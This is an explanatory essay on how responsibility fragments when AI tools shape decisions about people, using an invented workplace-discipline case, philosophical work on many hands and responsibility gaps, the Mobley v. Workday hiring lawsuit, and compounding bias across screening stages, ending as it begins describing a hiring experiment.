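# Who is responsible when AI shapes decisions about individuals and no one owns the whole process

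## How one decision about a person is divided among many parties

Organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to hire or dismiss, whose medical care to pay for, which student to discipline and which asylum seeker to believe. The AI system's output may be a score, a ranking or a written summary, and often a person still signs the decision. Several parties contribute to such a decision. A provider builds or sells the AI system. A deployer, such as an employer, an insurer or a university, uses it to make its own decisions. Within the deployer, some staff set the system up, some put questions to it, and others act on the answers.

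Accountability fragmentation is the division of a decision among parties, none of whom can explain or answer for all of it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a paper from a project partly funded by Microsoft, use the term for chains of companies that build, adapt and use AI. They argue that when several companies contribute to an outcome, the law cannot coherently hold one of them responsible for all of it. A decision can also be divided this way within a single office.

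### A complaint that ends in a warning

In an invented but ordinary case, a customer of a furniture company sends a 600-word email about a clerk on the delivery desk. He had rung three times about a missing wardrobe. He writes that the clerk was helpful on the first two calls, but on the third she was curt and hung up on him. Near the end of the email, he admits that he had been swearing at her.

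An officer in the personnel department asks the office AI assistant, which combines a language model with a search of the company's files, to "summarise this complaint and list any earlier problems with the employee's conduct." The search finds 31 other documents that mention the clerk. The assistant uses the five with the highest relevance scores and writes half a page about a rude call that the clerk cut short and two earlier complaints. In the last line, it adds that the files contain no recording of the call. The officer copies all but the last line into a form and sends it to the clerk's manager. The manager reads the form between two meetings and signs a written warning. In his letter to the clerk, he cites the complaint and "your record".

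Much of the evidence in the clerk's favour never reached the decision-maker. The summary omitted the customer's admission. Two letters from pleased customers ranked eighth and twelfth in the search. One of the earlier complainants had withdrawn the complaint a week later, but that message is in the customer-service mailbox, which the assistant cannot search.

Five parties contributed to the warning. One, the head of customer service, is the data owner, meaning the party that controls the records.

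| Party | What they control | What they can see | What they can truthfully deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The model and its usual way of shortening a text | Its own tests, and little of how this company uses the product | Knowing that anyone would use the assistant for discipline |
| IT staff | The configuration: which folders the assistant searches, the limit of five documents, and the system prompt (standing instructions that users do not see) | The settings, and perhaps a log of searches | Having read the complaint or heard of the clerk |
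| Data owner | What the complaints archive holds and who may search it | The full records, including the withdrawal | Knowing that the personnel department was looking into the clerk |
| Personnel officer | The request, and what goes on the form | The email and the assistant's answer, but not the 26 unused documents | Having decided anything, or having seen the letters of praise |
| Manager | The warning | The form, and the email if he asks for it | Having left anything out |

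All five denials are true, but the warning may still be unjust. None of the parties in the table had both the missing facts and the power to act on them.

### Emphasis and omission without disclosure

Nobody wrote anything false either. Facts gained weight or dropped out at four points, and nobody told the clerk about any of them.

The officer asked for problems, and an assistant that follows instructions well will return problems. If she had asked for the clerk's record with customers, the letters of praise would have matched the request too. The manager saw the answer on the form but not the officer's question.

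Ranking and cut-offs narrowed the material further. The search scores every document by how closely it matches the request, and the assistant uses only the top five. Praise scores badly against a request for problems, so the officer's wording and the IT department's limit together made praise less likely to reach the assistant, although neither party knew of the other's choice. The IT staff may have chosen the limit a year earlier to keep answers quick and cheap.

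The summary then left out the swearing. Nobody can cut 600 words to fifty without losing material, and no person chose this particular omission. The system prompt may have made it more likely, for instance if the IT staff had told the assistant to be brief and concentrate on points that need action. The provider may also have added standing instructions. *Position is Power* (2025) describes this layering, in which each organisation in a chain can add prompts that significantly change the model's behaviour, but can see only its own prompts.

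Finally, the officer passed on only part of the result. The line about the missing recording was on her screen, and leaving it off the form took no software at all. This is also the easiest of the losses to prove, because anyone who has the half-page and the form can lay them side by side. To prove the effect of the five-document limit, the clerk would need a log of the search, which the company may not have kept. (An invented case gives no idea, of course, how often any of this happens.)

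### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

The most widely used definition of accountability comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens. As presented in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), it describes a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face sanctions. Anyone who applies the definition has to settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances.

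Suppose the clerk appeals to a panel of two senior managers who can cancel the warning. The panel is a forum to which her manager must explain himself. He can explain one step, where he had a form listing a rude call and two earlier complaints. The panel can also question the personnel officer. But the IT staff answer to the head of IT for cost and reliability, and nobody has asked them to justify the number five to an employee. The provider answers to the company under a contract, if at all. Even if each of these relations works properly, together they don't produce a full explanation of the warning.

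Some authors use "accountability" differently, to mean a good quality that a person or even software can have. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, note that this usage has encouraged engineers to try to build "Accountable AI", and they prefer Bovens's sense, in which organisations must give the account. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation that makes a similar point, that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. The furniture company followed that rule, since a manager made the decision, but the rule did not address how little was left for him to decide by the time the form reached him.

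A person is morally responsible for what she deserves blame or praise for, whether or not anyone asks her to answer for it. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) sets out the standard view that a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as her acts or omissions helped to cause it and she acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. The causal condition is either met or not, but the condition about ignorance and compulsion can be met to different degrees, so the officer may bear more responsibility than the IT staff and less than the manager.

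Liability is the legal duty to answer for a harm, for instance by paying compensation. It can fall on someone who did nothing blameworthy. Cooper and colleagues mention parties whom the rules single out because they can afford to pay or hold senior positions in an organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that writers often confuse liability with responsibility, and that focusing narrowly on who must pay obscures the question of who owes an explanation. The clerk, for example, might win money from the company without ever learning why she got the warning.

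### The problem of many hands

The phrase "the problem of many hands" comes from a paper about government, Thompson's "Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands" (1980). So many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to call any one of them morally responsible for it. The usual responses were to assign responsibility by rank or to the group as a whole. Thompson thought both distort the idea of moral responsibility. He argued for judging each official personally, by whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

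In the later essay he argues that when only individuals are blamed, people who could not have prevented the outcome suffer for it, or a leader "takes responsibility" and nothing happens to him. Blaming only the organisation makes everyone in it equally guilty or equally excused. He then spends much of the essay attacking the excuses that the furniture company's staff would use.

The officer's best excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", since any colleague would have asked the assistant much the same thing. Thompson answers that if this excuses her, it excuses each colleague too, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other act been sufficient. Ignorance excuses people only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Failing to foresee that a summary would omit this customer's swearing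 does not excuse the head of personnel, because she should have known that summaries omit things. People who say "I had no choice" usually had choices but disliked them. Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly, because one identifiable person failed to open the email even though nobody alone caused "the unjust warning".

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues restate the four barriers to accountability she described: many hands, the habit of treating software errors as unavoidable "bugs", the habit of blaming the computer, and software companies' practice of owning a product while disclaiming liability for it. Software adds to the number of people involved because programmers build it from components that others wrote. Her example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known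 accidents in the 1980s. The number of people involved, from programmers to executives, obscured the roles of key individuals.

### The responsibility gap, and the case against it

Thompson assumed that the responsible people exist but are hard to identify. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias made the more radical claim that for some actions of learning machines, no one is responsible.

Matthias argues that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual transfers control from manufacturer to operator because it specifies what the machine will do. For example, an owner who burns the house down while using a candle properly is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Machines that keep learning after delivery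 disrupt this transfer of control. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in the building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own parameters. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly bear the responsibility because nobody had enough control.

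Matthias treats moral responsibility and liability together for most of the paper. This makes the gap look wider than it need be, because a legislature can order the lift's owner to pay without finding her at fault. His argument also fits the clerk's case badly. In a footnote about software that detects lung cancer cells, he sets aside the obvious remedy of having a human expert check each diagnosis, because the software is meant for places that have no expert. The furniture company has a manager who could read the email in three minutes. Matthias does add that supervision can be impossible for economic reasons, and a personnel department with two hundred complaints a week might claim this, but the company decided how many people work in that department.

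This leads to the main objection to the responsibility gap, which is that responsibility for what such systems do is shared or evaded, and seldom missing. Thompson wrote about oil spills, bank failures and terrorist attacks rather than AI, but his treatment of excuses supports the objection, and so does one of his cases. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 announced that it did not aim to assign individual blame. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". By that account, the commissioners could have named people but had political reasons not to. Cooper and colleagues report that Nissenbaum also expected people not to step forward, either because they were genuinely puzzled or because they were intentionally avoiding responsibility. Matthias's argument covers only the puzzlement. Yet in an interview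 with The Irish Times (2023), he said that the way to close the gap is to take on big technology firms, including Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". That remedy seems aimed more at evasion than at cases where no one is responsible.

Thompson concedes that after a disaster, the harm can exceed everything the individuals did wrong, added together. One written warning is not a harm of that size, but the five-document limit applies to every employee the personnel department looks up. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, distinguish the "retail bias" of one person's decisions from the "wholesale bias" of a mechanism that processes everybody. A setting that nobody would call a serious fault can do serious harm when it is applied to everybody, and the clerk's colleagues may find that no individual's share of blame is proportionate to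 the damage. Thompson's remedy is to appoint people in advance who have the knowledge and independence to oversee the design of the process, and to blame them if they fail to do so. The furniture company had not assigned anyone to check what the assistant leaves out.

### The moral crumple zone

When many parties share responsibility and most of them are out of sight, blame tends to fall on whoever is closest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, who takes the blame for something she had limited control over.

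Elish develops the idea from accidents. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they wrongly thought it held too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer the level from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. Newspapers reported human error. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic and killed all 228 people on board. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that aircraft. Elish also points out that under American rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a problem with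 the handover itself can only be counted as the pilot's failure.

When an office assistant comes with a notice telling users to check its output, responsibility for anything it omits falls on the person who did not check. According to Adensamer and colleagues, employees who decide with algorithmic support usually keep the final responsibility, but mostly have no say in whether or how to use the tool and must work faster than before. Automation bias, the known tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence, makes them even less likely to check. The researchers call the result inside organisations a "responsibility vacuum". With the Vienna Chamber of Labour, they developed a digital tool for mapping who is responsible for what when an employer introduces such a system.

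Elish's idea has limits, most of which she states. She writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Her cases are famous accidents, and she expects crumple zones to form in the first days of heavy press coverage, which a written warning never gets. The Therac-25 accidents, by contrast, came to light slowly, after months of inquiry, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The furniture company's manager also had time to ask for the email, unlike a pilot with four minutes before a crash. It is fair to blame him for missing the swearing, but blaming him for missing the withdrawn complaint, which was in a mailbox that neither he nor the assistant could search, would make him a crumple zone.

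### The accountability horizon

How much blame each party deserves therefore depends heavily on how far it can see along the supply chain. Cobbe and colleagues call the point beyond which an actor cannot see its accountability horizon. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but it may know nothing past that. In one of their examples, a university that buys exam-proctoring software may in fact be using Amazon's facial recognition, which the software company has repackaged.

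Each party also knows only part of what is needed to assess risk. Providers know how they trained and tested a model but not what customers will do with it, while customers know the use but typically have no access to the model. Cobbe and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone in many such chains can assess risk reliably, however conscientious they are. The chain may also change each time, because the result of one step determines which service receives the data next. Reed and colleagues add that some risks arise only when components interact, so no supplier could have passed on a warning about them.

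AI supply chains are long. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model providers and used software to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. They found about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after dropping those that rarely appear. The map leaves out private deals and everything that happens inside an organisation. In the clerk's case, for example, the personnel officer could not see the settings of the IT staff, who worked in another department of the same company.

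The horizon beyond which a deployer cannot see is partly the result of providers' choices. Cobbe and colleagues argue that providers write contracts that keep control of the technology in their hands while disclaiming legal accountability for how it is used, and that they reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at will. Customers, especially small ones, must accept the standard terms or go without. A provider that profits from this arrangement has less excuse for its ignorance than the clerk's manager has. Cobbe and colleagues discuss measures that would extend the horizon, such as tracking data as it moves and requiring providers to find out who their customers are, though the second would extend it by only a step or two.

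The furniture company is still responsible. Reed and colleagues hold that where AI only analyses and presents information, an organisation's duties to its regulators do not change, and that it must train its staff not to rubber-stamp the output. The company therefore has to answer for the warning, but it may be unable to explain it. If the clerk asks why she got it, the manager has his form, and the officer may have kept the half-page. But if the IT staff did not log which five documents the assistant used, someone would have to reread all 31 to tell her what in the other 26 might have helped her.

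## The lawsuit over Workday's applicant screening

People who apply for jobs online often can't tell whether anyone at the employer read their application, or which company made the software that sorted it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a closely watched American lawsuit, a rejected applicant is suing Workday, alleging that its screening system discriminates. No court has found that it does. The rulings so far concern whom applicants can sue, who may join the case and what evidence each side has to hand over.

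### A hundred rejections and one defendant

Workday sells subscriptions to a personnel software platform that collects job applications on the subscriber's own website and can also screen them. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through this platform without getting any. Judge Rita Lin recounts his allegations in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. The requirements for one job, at Hewlett Packard, mirrored those of the contract work he was already doing there. He applied to Unum, an insurer, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50 a.m.

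Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, and his complaint named no employer (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). This fits what he alleges, because any single employer could reply that it turned down one candidate for one job. The pattern appears only across employers, all of which used Workday. Judge Lin compared his situation to that of one employer rejecting more than a hundred qualified applicants with his traits, and she thought his position even more compelling because the employers came from many industries.

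That comparison favors him. His hundred applications shared one work history, so a weakness in his CV that had nothing to do with race, age or disability would count a hundred times. He also didn't state in his complaint who got the jobs. A rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that nobody read the application, but it could have come from a simple filter the employer had set up itself. Lin, however, was ruling on a motion to dismiss, for which a judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decides only whether they make the claim plausible.

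### The provider as the employer's agent

Federal law forbids discrimination by an "employer" or an "employment agency". Workday argued that it is neither, since it sells software. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because it did not support any theory under which the law would cover Workday. Mobley amended the complaint, and Lin accepted one such theory in July 2024.

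She again rejected the idea that Workday is an employment agency, because agencies find candidates for employers and Mobley had found the advertisements himself. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Several federal appeals courts had held that an outside firm can be liable in its own right when an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform. Rejecting applicants is such a function, and the complaint plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated it to Workday.

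Lin considered it irrelevant that software did the screening. In an older case, an appeals court had held an outside administrator liable as the employer's agent for calculating pensions from mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. Lin wrote that, on Workday's reasoning, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculation.

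At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical provider that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew what was happening. If the statutes don't cover the provider either, nobody is liable for a deliberate act of discrimination. Lin called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address". It differs from the responsibility gap that Matthias described, because the provider in her example is plainly to blame and only a legal definition would prevent it from being held liable.

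The hypothetical case concerns intentional discrimination, a claim that Lin dismissed in Mobley's own lawsuit because knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it. Lin let Mobley proceed with his claims of disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral tool disadvantages a protected group, whatever anyone intended. He may ask to restore the dismissed claims if evidence of intent emerges.

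### The spreadsheet comparison

Lin distinguished Workday from software companies that are not answerable for their customers' hiring. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over forty, she wrote, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in determining whom to hire. The same is true of the company whose email program sends the rejections. The complaint alleges that Workday's software does play a part, because it recommends some candidates and rejects others.

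She used the comparison again in the district court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) to decide which applicants may join the case. One of the Workday tools at issue, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and from the application and reports how well they match, as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Applicants who got a "low" could qualify, but not those whom the platform screened only by criteria that the employer alone had selected.

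A haulage company might tell Workday's platform to reject everyone who answers "no" to "Do you hold a lorry licence?" The company chose that criterion, so it alone must defend it. If the company instead turns on the matching tool and interviews only applicants rated "strong", Workday's model determines how much a former bus driver's experience counts.

Mobley also alleges that a second tool, the Workday Assessment Connector, can detect that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. Workday's lawyers told the court that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI features. If Mobley is right, the software applies the employer's own bias systematically, and the spreadsheet comparison doesn't settle who is responsible. Lin left it to a later stage to decide how much of any disparity comes from employers' preferences rather than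 Workday's algorithms.

Chang proposes using the "decisional weight" of software to determine whether its provider is an agent. A searchable database of candidates has none, and automatic rejection has a great deal. For recommendations that a recruiter reviews, he would look at what recruiters do in practice. The provider is an agent if they almost never override the software, but not if they treat its advice as one input among several. This is sensible, but it makes the provider's legal position depend on the habits of recruiters who work for someone else, and an applicant would need evidence of those habits from each employer. So far, Lin has let applicants into the case regardless of how much weight their employers gave to the recommendations.

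### Control over a tool that employers cannot inspect

Workday has replied that it doesn't recommend or screen out anyone, and that customers can turn its AI features on or off or ignore them. Lin contrasted this with Workday's website, which advertised that the software saves time "by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". She also held that software can participate in a decision without making the final rejection.

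Workday also argued that the word "agent" in the statutes makes employers answer for their agents but doesn't make the agents themselves liable. It relied on an appeals court ruling that individual supervisors can't be sued. Lin held that Workday had raised the point too late and was wrong anyway. The appeals court had wanted to protect individuals with limited resources. It had also reasoned that suing supervisors was unnecessary, because an employer that has to pay damages will soon correct its supervisors.

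The employers' ignorance of the tool matters to that second reason because an employer can correct a supervisor but not an algorithm it can't see. Lin therefore treated the customers' lack of tight control over Workday as a reason to hold Workday liable separately. Yet under the common law, an agent acts on another's behalf and subject to the other's control. Chang explains that the employer cannot inspect the provider's decision rules or supervise them as they run, so on a formal reading the employer lacks control, the provider is an independent contractor, and the statutes don't cover it. For Lin's reasoning to hold, employers must have enough control over Workday to make it their agent, but too little for a suit against them alone to correct the algorithm.

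Chang argues that the right to control is enough to establish agency, whether or not the employer uses it. An employer can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and override any one of them. He cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the common law, under which a person can be an agent even if the principal is not allowed to direct that person's professional judgement.

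This seems a reasonable way to make the provider liable, but it describes human oversight poorly. Human oversight here means review by someone with the information, time and authority to change the outcome. A client can ask a lawyer for her reasons. An employer that receives the word "low" has the authority to ignore it, but little basis for telling which of four hundred "low" ratings are mistakes.

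Chang rejects the objection that this kind of liability would cripple the software industry. He argues that staffing agencies have faced it for decades, and that providers and employers can divide the cost by contract. He describes this as arm's-length negotiation, but Cobbe and colleagues describe standard terms that small customers must accept, which suggests that a provider could often pass the cost back to the employer. Chang also accepts that the theory doesn't cover the publisher of an openly available model. An employer that downloads one and builds its own screening tool would be solely liable for it.

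### Who may join, and under which law

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must opt in to. Anyone aged 40 or over can join if they have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". That phrase covers applicants whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, if the employer received the result or the software rejected them automatically.

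Workday objected that Mobley and the four people who had joined him by then were unqualified for some of the jobs, sometimes left clues to their age out of their applications, and received some interviews or offers. Lin replied that the members share the central question of whether the system puts people over forty at a disadvantage. They allege that they had to compete on unequal terms, an injury that does not depend on whether they would have got the job. Their qualifications could still affect their right to damages.

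Reports of the case often cite a figure of 1.1 billion applications. Chang describes these as "processed" applications and treats them as making up the collective. The 2025 order quotes Workday's own filing, which says that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" in the period. As worded, the figure includes all rejections made using Workday, whether or not AI made them. It therefore covers applicants under forty, applications that a recruiter read and turned down, and employers that never switched on the AI features. It also counts applications rather than people, some of whom sent hundreds. Workday said there could be hundreds of millions of plaintiffs, and Lin called the 1.1 billion a rough estimate that did not account for the limits she had set.

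Workday then tried to exclude the screening features of HiredScore, a company it had bought in 2024, arguing that they were a separate product with different algorithms. In July 2025 Lin kept them in the case for the time being. HR Dive reported that she also ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled AI features.

The entire collective action could still fail on a point of law. Workday argues that the federal age statute lets employees, but not applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have taken that view, but Lin disagrees. According to Chang, Workday asked in March 2026 for permission to appeal before the case ends. Without permission, it could presumably still raise the point in an ordinary appeal afterward.

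Mobley had sued only Workday, which at first made it hard for him to bring a claim under California's anti-discrimination law. In 2024 he claimed that Workday had aided and abetted discrimination by its customers. Lin dismissed the claim because he had not identified any employer that discriminated or alleged that Workday knew of the discrimination. A later complaint, which added three named plaintiffs, claimed that Workday was directly liable for its own conduct. Lin allowed this claim on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, under which an agent is liable for its own conduct even if the employer is not.

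Workday had also argued that California law should not apply to applicants elsewhere. Lin replied that the company allegedly designs and runs the tools at its California headquarters, so the conduct took place in the state. In the same ruling, she let one plaintiff pursue a claim that the software had picked up signs of illness, such as medical leave, and screened her out. The plaintiffs had also added a theory that Workday is liable as a direct employer because it uses its tools on its own applicants. Lin struck it out because they did not have permission to add it.

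The court has set a hearing for 9 March 2027 on whether the case can also proceed as a class action, in which one judgment can bind people who never signed up. Whether the software discriminates will be decided later.

### Who holds the evidence

To show that a tool has a disparate impact on older applicants, the plaintiffs need to know each applicant's age and the result the tool gave. To show what those results led to, they also need the employers' decisions. They must get this information through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused two of their main requests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe the rulings in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

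The plaintiffs had asked Workday for its customers' applicant data. A party to a lawsuit must produce documents that it controls, and Beeler held that Workday does not control this data because it has no legal right to obtain it from its customers on demand. Workday's contracts let it produce a customer's data under a court order, but she did not think this amounted to control. A year earlier, when considering how to notify people about the case, Lin had noted that Workday hosts the data and had inferred from the same contract term that Workday could probably access it.

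The plaintiffs then demanded the data from customers, some of whom told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work it out together. As in the clerk's case, where each party could truthfully say that someone else had made the decision, the parties here say that someone else should provide the records.

Beeler also refused access to the results of Workday's bias testing. Attorney-client privilege protected them because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice. The plaintiffs pointed out that Workday's "AI Fact Sheet" mentions the testing, but Beeler held that mentioning it outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. There is a good reason for this rule, since a company might stop testing its products candidly if it had to give every result to its opponents. Still, it means applicants know that Workday tested for bias but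 not what the results were. Maatman and colleagues advise companies that use AI in hiring to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the same protection applies.

Each refusal makes the other more serious. The plaintiffs' experts would hardly need Workday's test results if they had the applicant data, because they could run their own tests. If they had Workday's results, they could do without some of the data.

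Beeler did order Workday to give the plaintiffs the workforce reports it files with the government. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, and she found that the reports bear on what it knew about disparities. The standard report, the EEO-1, counts employees by job category, sex and race. It doesn't include employees' ages or any data on rejected applicants.

The plaintiffs' own lawyers caused some of their difficulty. In the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had received Workday's customer list in October 2025 but by January had not demanded documents from any customer. They had apparently not downloaded some of what Workday had sent them.

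The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, could investigate without depending on private lawyers. It filed a brief supporting Mobley's case in 2024. But according to Maatman and colleagues, it told its staff in September 2025 to close all investigations of disparate impact claims.

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in a California state court in January 2026 against another provider of hiring software, rely instead on the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar state law. These laws regulate companies that compile reports about people, and they give those people the right to see and dispute the reports. Applicants who sue under them don't have to prove that anyone discriminated. Chang connects the choice of laws to the fact that Eightfold's software only makes recommendations for a recruiter to review, which would make it harder to call the company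 an agent.

### Three stages that pass and a process that fails

Even complete data from one provider might not reveal unfairness, because an applicant usually has to pass screening by several tools and people. American regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's rate, regulators expect the employer to show that its procedure is related to the job.

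Suppose 8,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to a large employer. Software from one provider screens their CVs, a second provider runs an online test, and the employer's staff interview the remaining applicants. At each stage, 50% of the remaining applicants from group A pass, compared with 45% from group B.

| | Group A | Group B | B's pass rate at this stage, relative to A's | B's success rate so far, relative to A's |
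|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 8,000 | 8,000 | | |
| Passed CV screening | 4,000 | 3,600 | 90% | 90% |
| Passed online test | 2,000 | 1,620 | 90% | 81% |
| Passed interview and got a job | 1,000 | 729 | 90% | 72.9% |

Each stage passes the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.9, but the whole process fails it because the ratios multiply: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Group B gets 271 fewer jobs from the same number of applications. Each of the three stages would need a ratio of about 93% to keep the overall ratio at 80%. If each stage only just met the rule, the overall ratio would be about 51%.

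Both providers could truthfully tell the employer that their products comply. Only the employer could easily multiply the three figures together, and it may see no reason to, since each looks fine. Chang notes that the federal guidelines on selection procedures start with the total process and turn to its parts if the total shows a disparity. But *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) finds that the rules leave it unclear whether employers must comply at screening, at interview or at the final choice. It also finds that rules requiring an audit of "the automated tool" don't define the tool when a hiring system combines parts from several companies.

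Their main argument is that some bias arises only when components interact, so testing each one separately can't find it. One of their examples combines a program that extracts information from CVs, a ranking algorithm and a cut-off set by the employer. Invented numbers show how the last two can interact. Of 100 applicants in each group, the algorithm gives 60 people from group A and 54 from group B a score above 50, a ratio of 90%. It gives 20 people from group A and 12 from group B a score above 80, a ratio of 60%. The provider tests the algorithm with a cut-off of 50 and finds no problem, but the employer has few vacancies and sets the cut-off at 80. The algorithm only assigns scores, and the cut-off has no effect without them, so the bias can't be attributed to either one alone.

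Providers may also aim for different kinds of fairness. One may try to ignore race while another tries to equalise selection rates, and Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that common measures of fairness can't all be satisfied at once. A system that combines these providers' components may not meet any consistent standard.

They also tell a fictional story about who would have to put things right. An employer licenses a screening platform. Eighteen months into the contract, the platform's owner buys the firm that developed its matching model, and the version in use no longer matches the fairness documents. A recruiter notices that applicants from certain groups keep dropping out. The platform's owner blames the employer's cut-offs, and the employer blames the model. Nobody can establish whether the problem began before or after the purchase, and several parties would have to make changes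 to fix it, with no agreed procedure. Workday's attempt to separate HiredScore from its other products resembles part of this story, although in the lawsuit a judge could refuse to let the company's internal boundaries determine who was in the case.

Sharma and Molamohammadi propose auditing the whole system as an employer uses it. Auditors would list every component and who controls it, then test the components separately and together. They would do this before the employer starts using the system and after major updates, with further checks at least every quarter. Employers and providers would record the software version and cut-offs used for each decision, and any human override. Contracts would specify who must correct what, and by when.

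The records are perhaps the most useful part, because without them an audit in 2027 might not be able to reconstruct a rejection from 2025. The provider may not have kept the old model, and the employer may have forgotten which settings it used.

The researchers present these measures as starting points not yet tested in practice. The obvious obstacle is access, since providers can decline to take part by citing trade secrets, and New York City's audit law, for example, puts all the duties on employers. Sharma and Molamohammadi also claim that no single party could see enough to audit the whole process even if everyone cooperated, which seems too strong. Workday told the court in 2025 that it can identify the score its matching tool gave an applicant if the customer consents. An auditor with the same consent could combine those scores with the employer's interview and hiring records. The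 larger problem seems to be that the parties are reluctant to share their information, and Beeler's ruling on privilege gives them another reason to keep their test results with their lawyers.

A whole-system audit would also cover only one employer. It would detect the 72.9% in the table, but Mobley complains of more than a hundred rejections by many different employers. Even if the disparity at each employer were too small to flag, an older applicant could still lose many interviews over several years of searching. Measuring that would require combining the records of many Workday customers, which Workday hosts but, according to the May 2026 ruling, does not control.

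## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

Employers that use screening software often answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. Workday made a similar argument in court, saying that its customers can ignore its AI features. Human review seems common. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Kyra Wilson, a doctoral student who studies AI in hiring, cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without it. Some AI laws also require human oversight. If such review works, it matters less how many parties handled a decision earlier, because the reviewer can correct it.

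The usual reason to doubt human review is automation bias, which can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong recommendation despite the evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and overrule correct advice. Researchers have studied this mostly by asking members of the public to imagine that they are recruiters, colleagues or jurors. These experiments are good at isolating causes, but the participants are not risking their careers, and their decisions do not affect real applicants.

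### Shortlists that match the advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist job applicants. Each participant read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, with their race signalled by names and club memberships. An earlier panel had rated these four men's CVs as similarly good. The fifth man's CV, written for a different occupation, was included to disguise the study's purpose and catch participants who weren't paying attention. Anyone who passed over him had to choose two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

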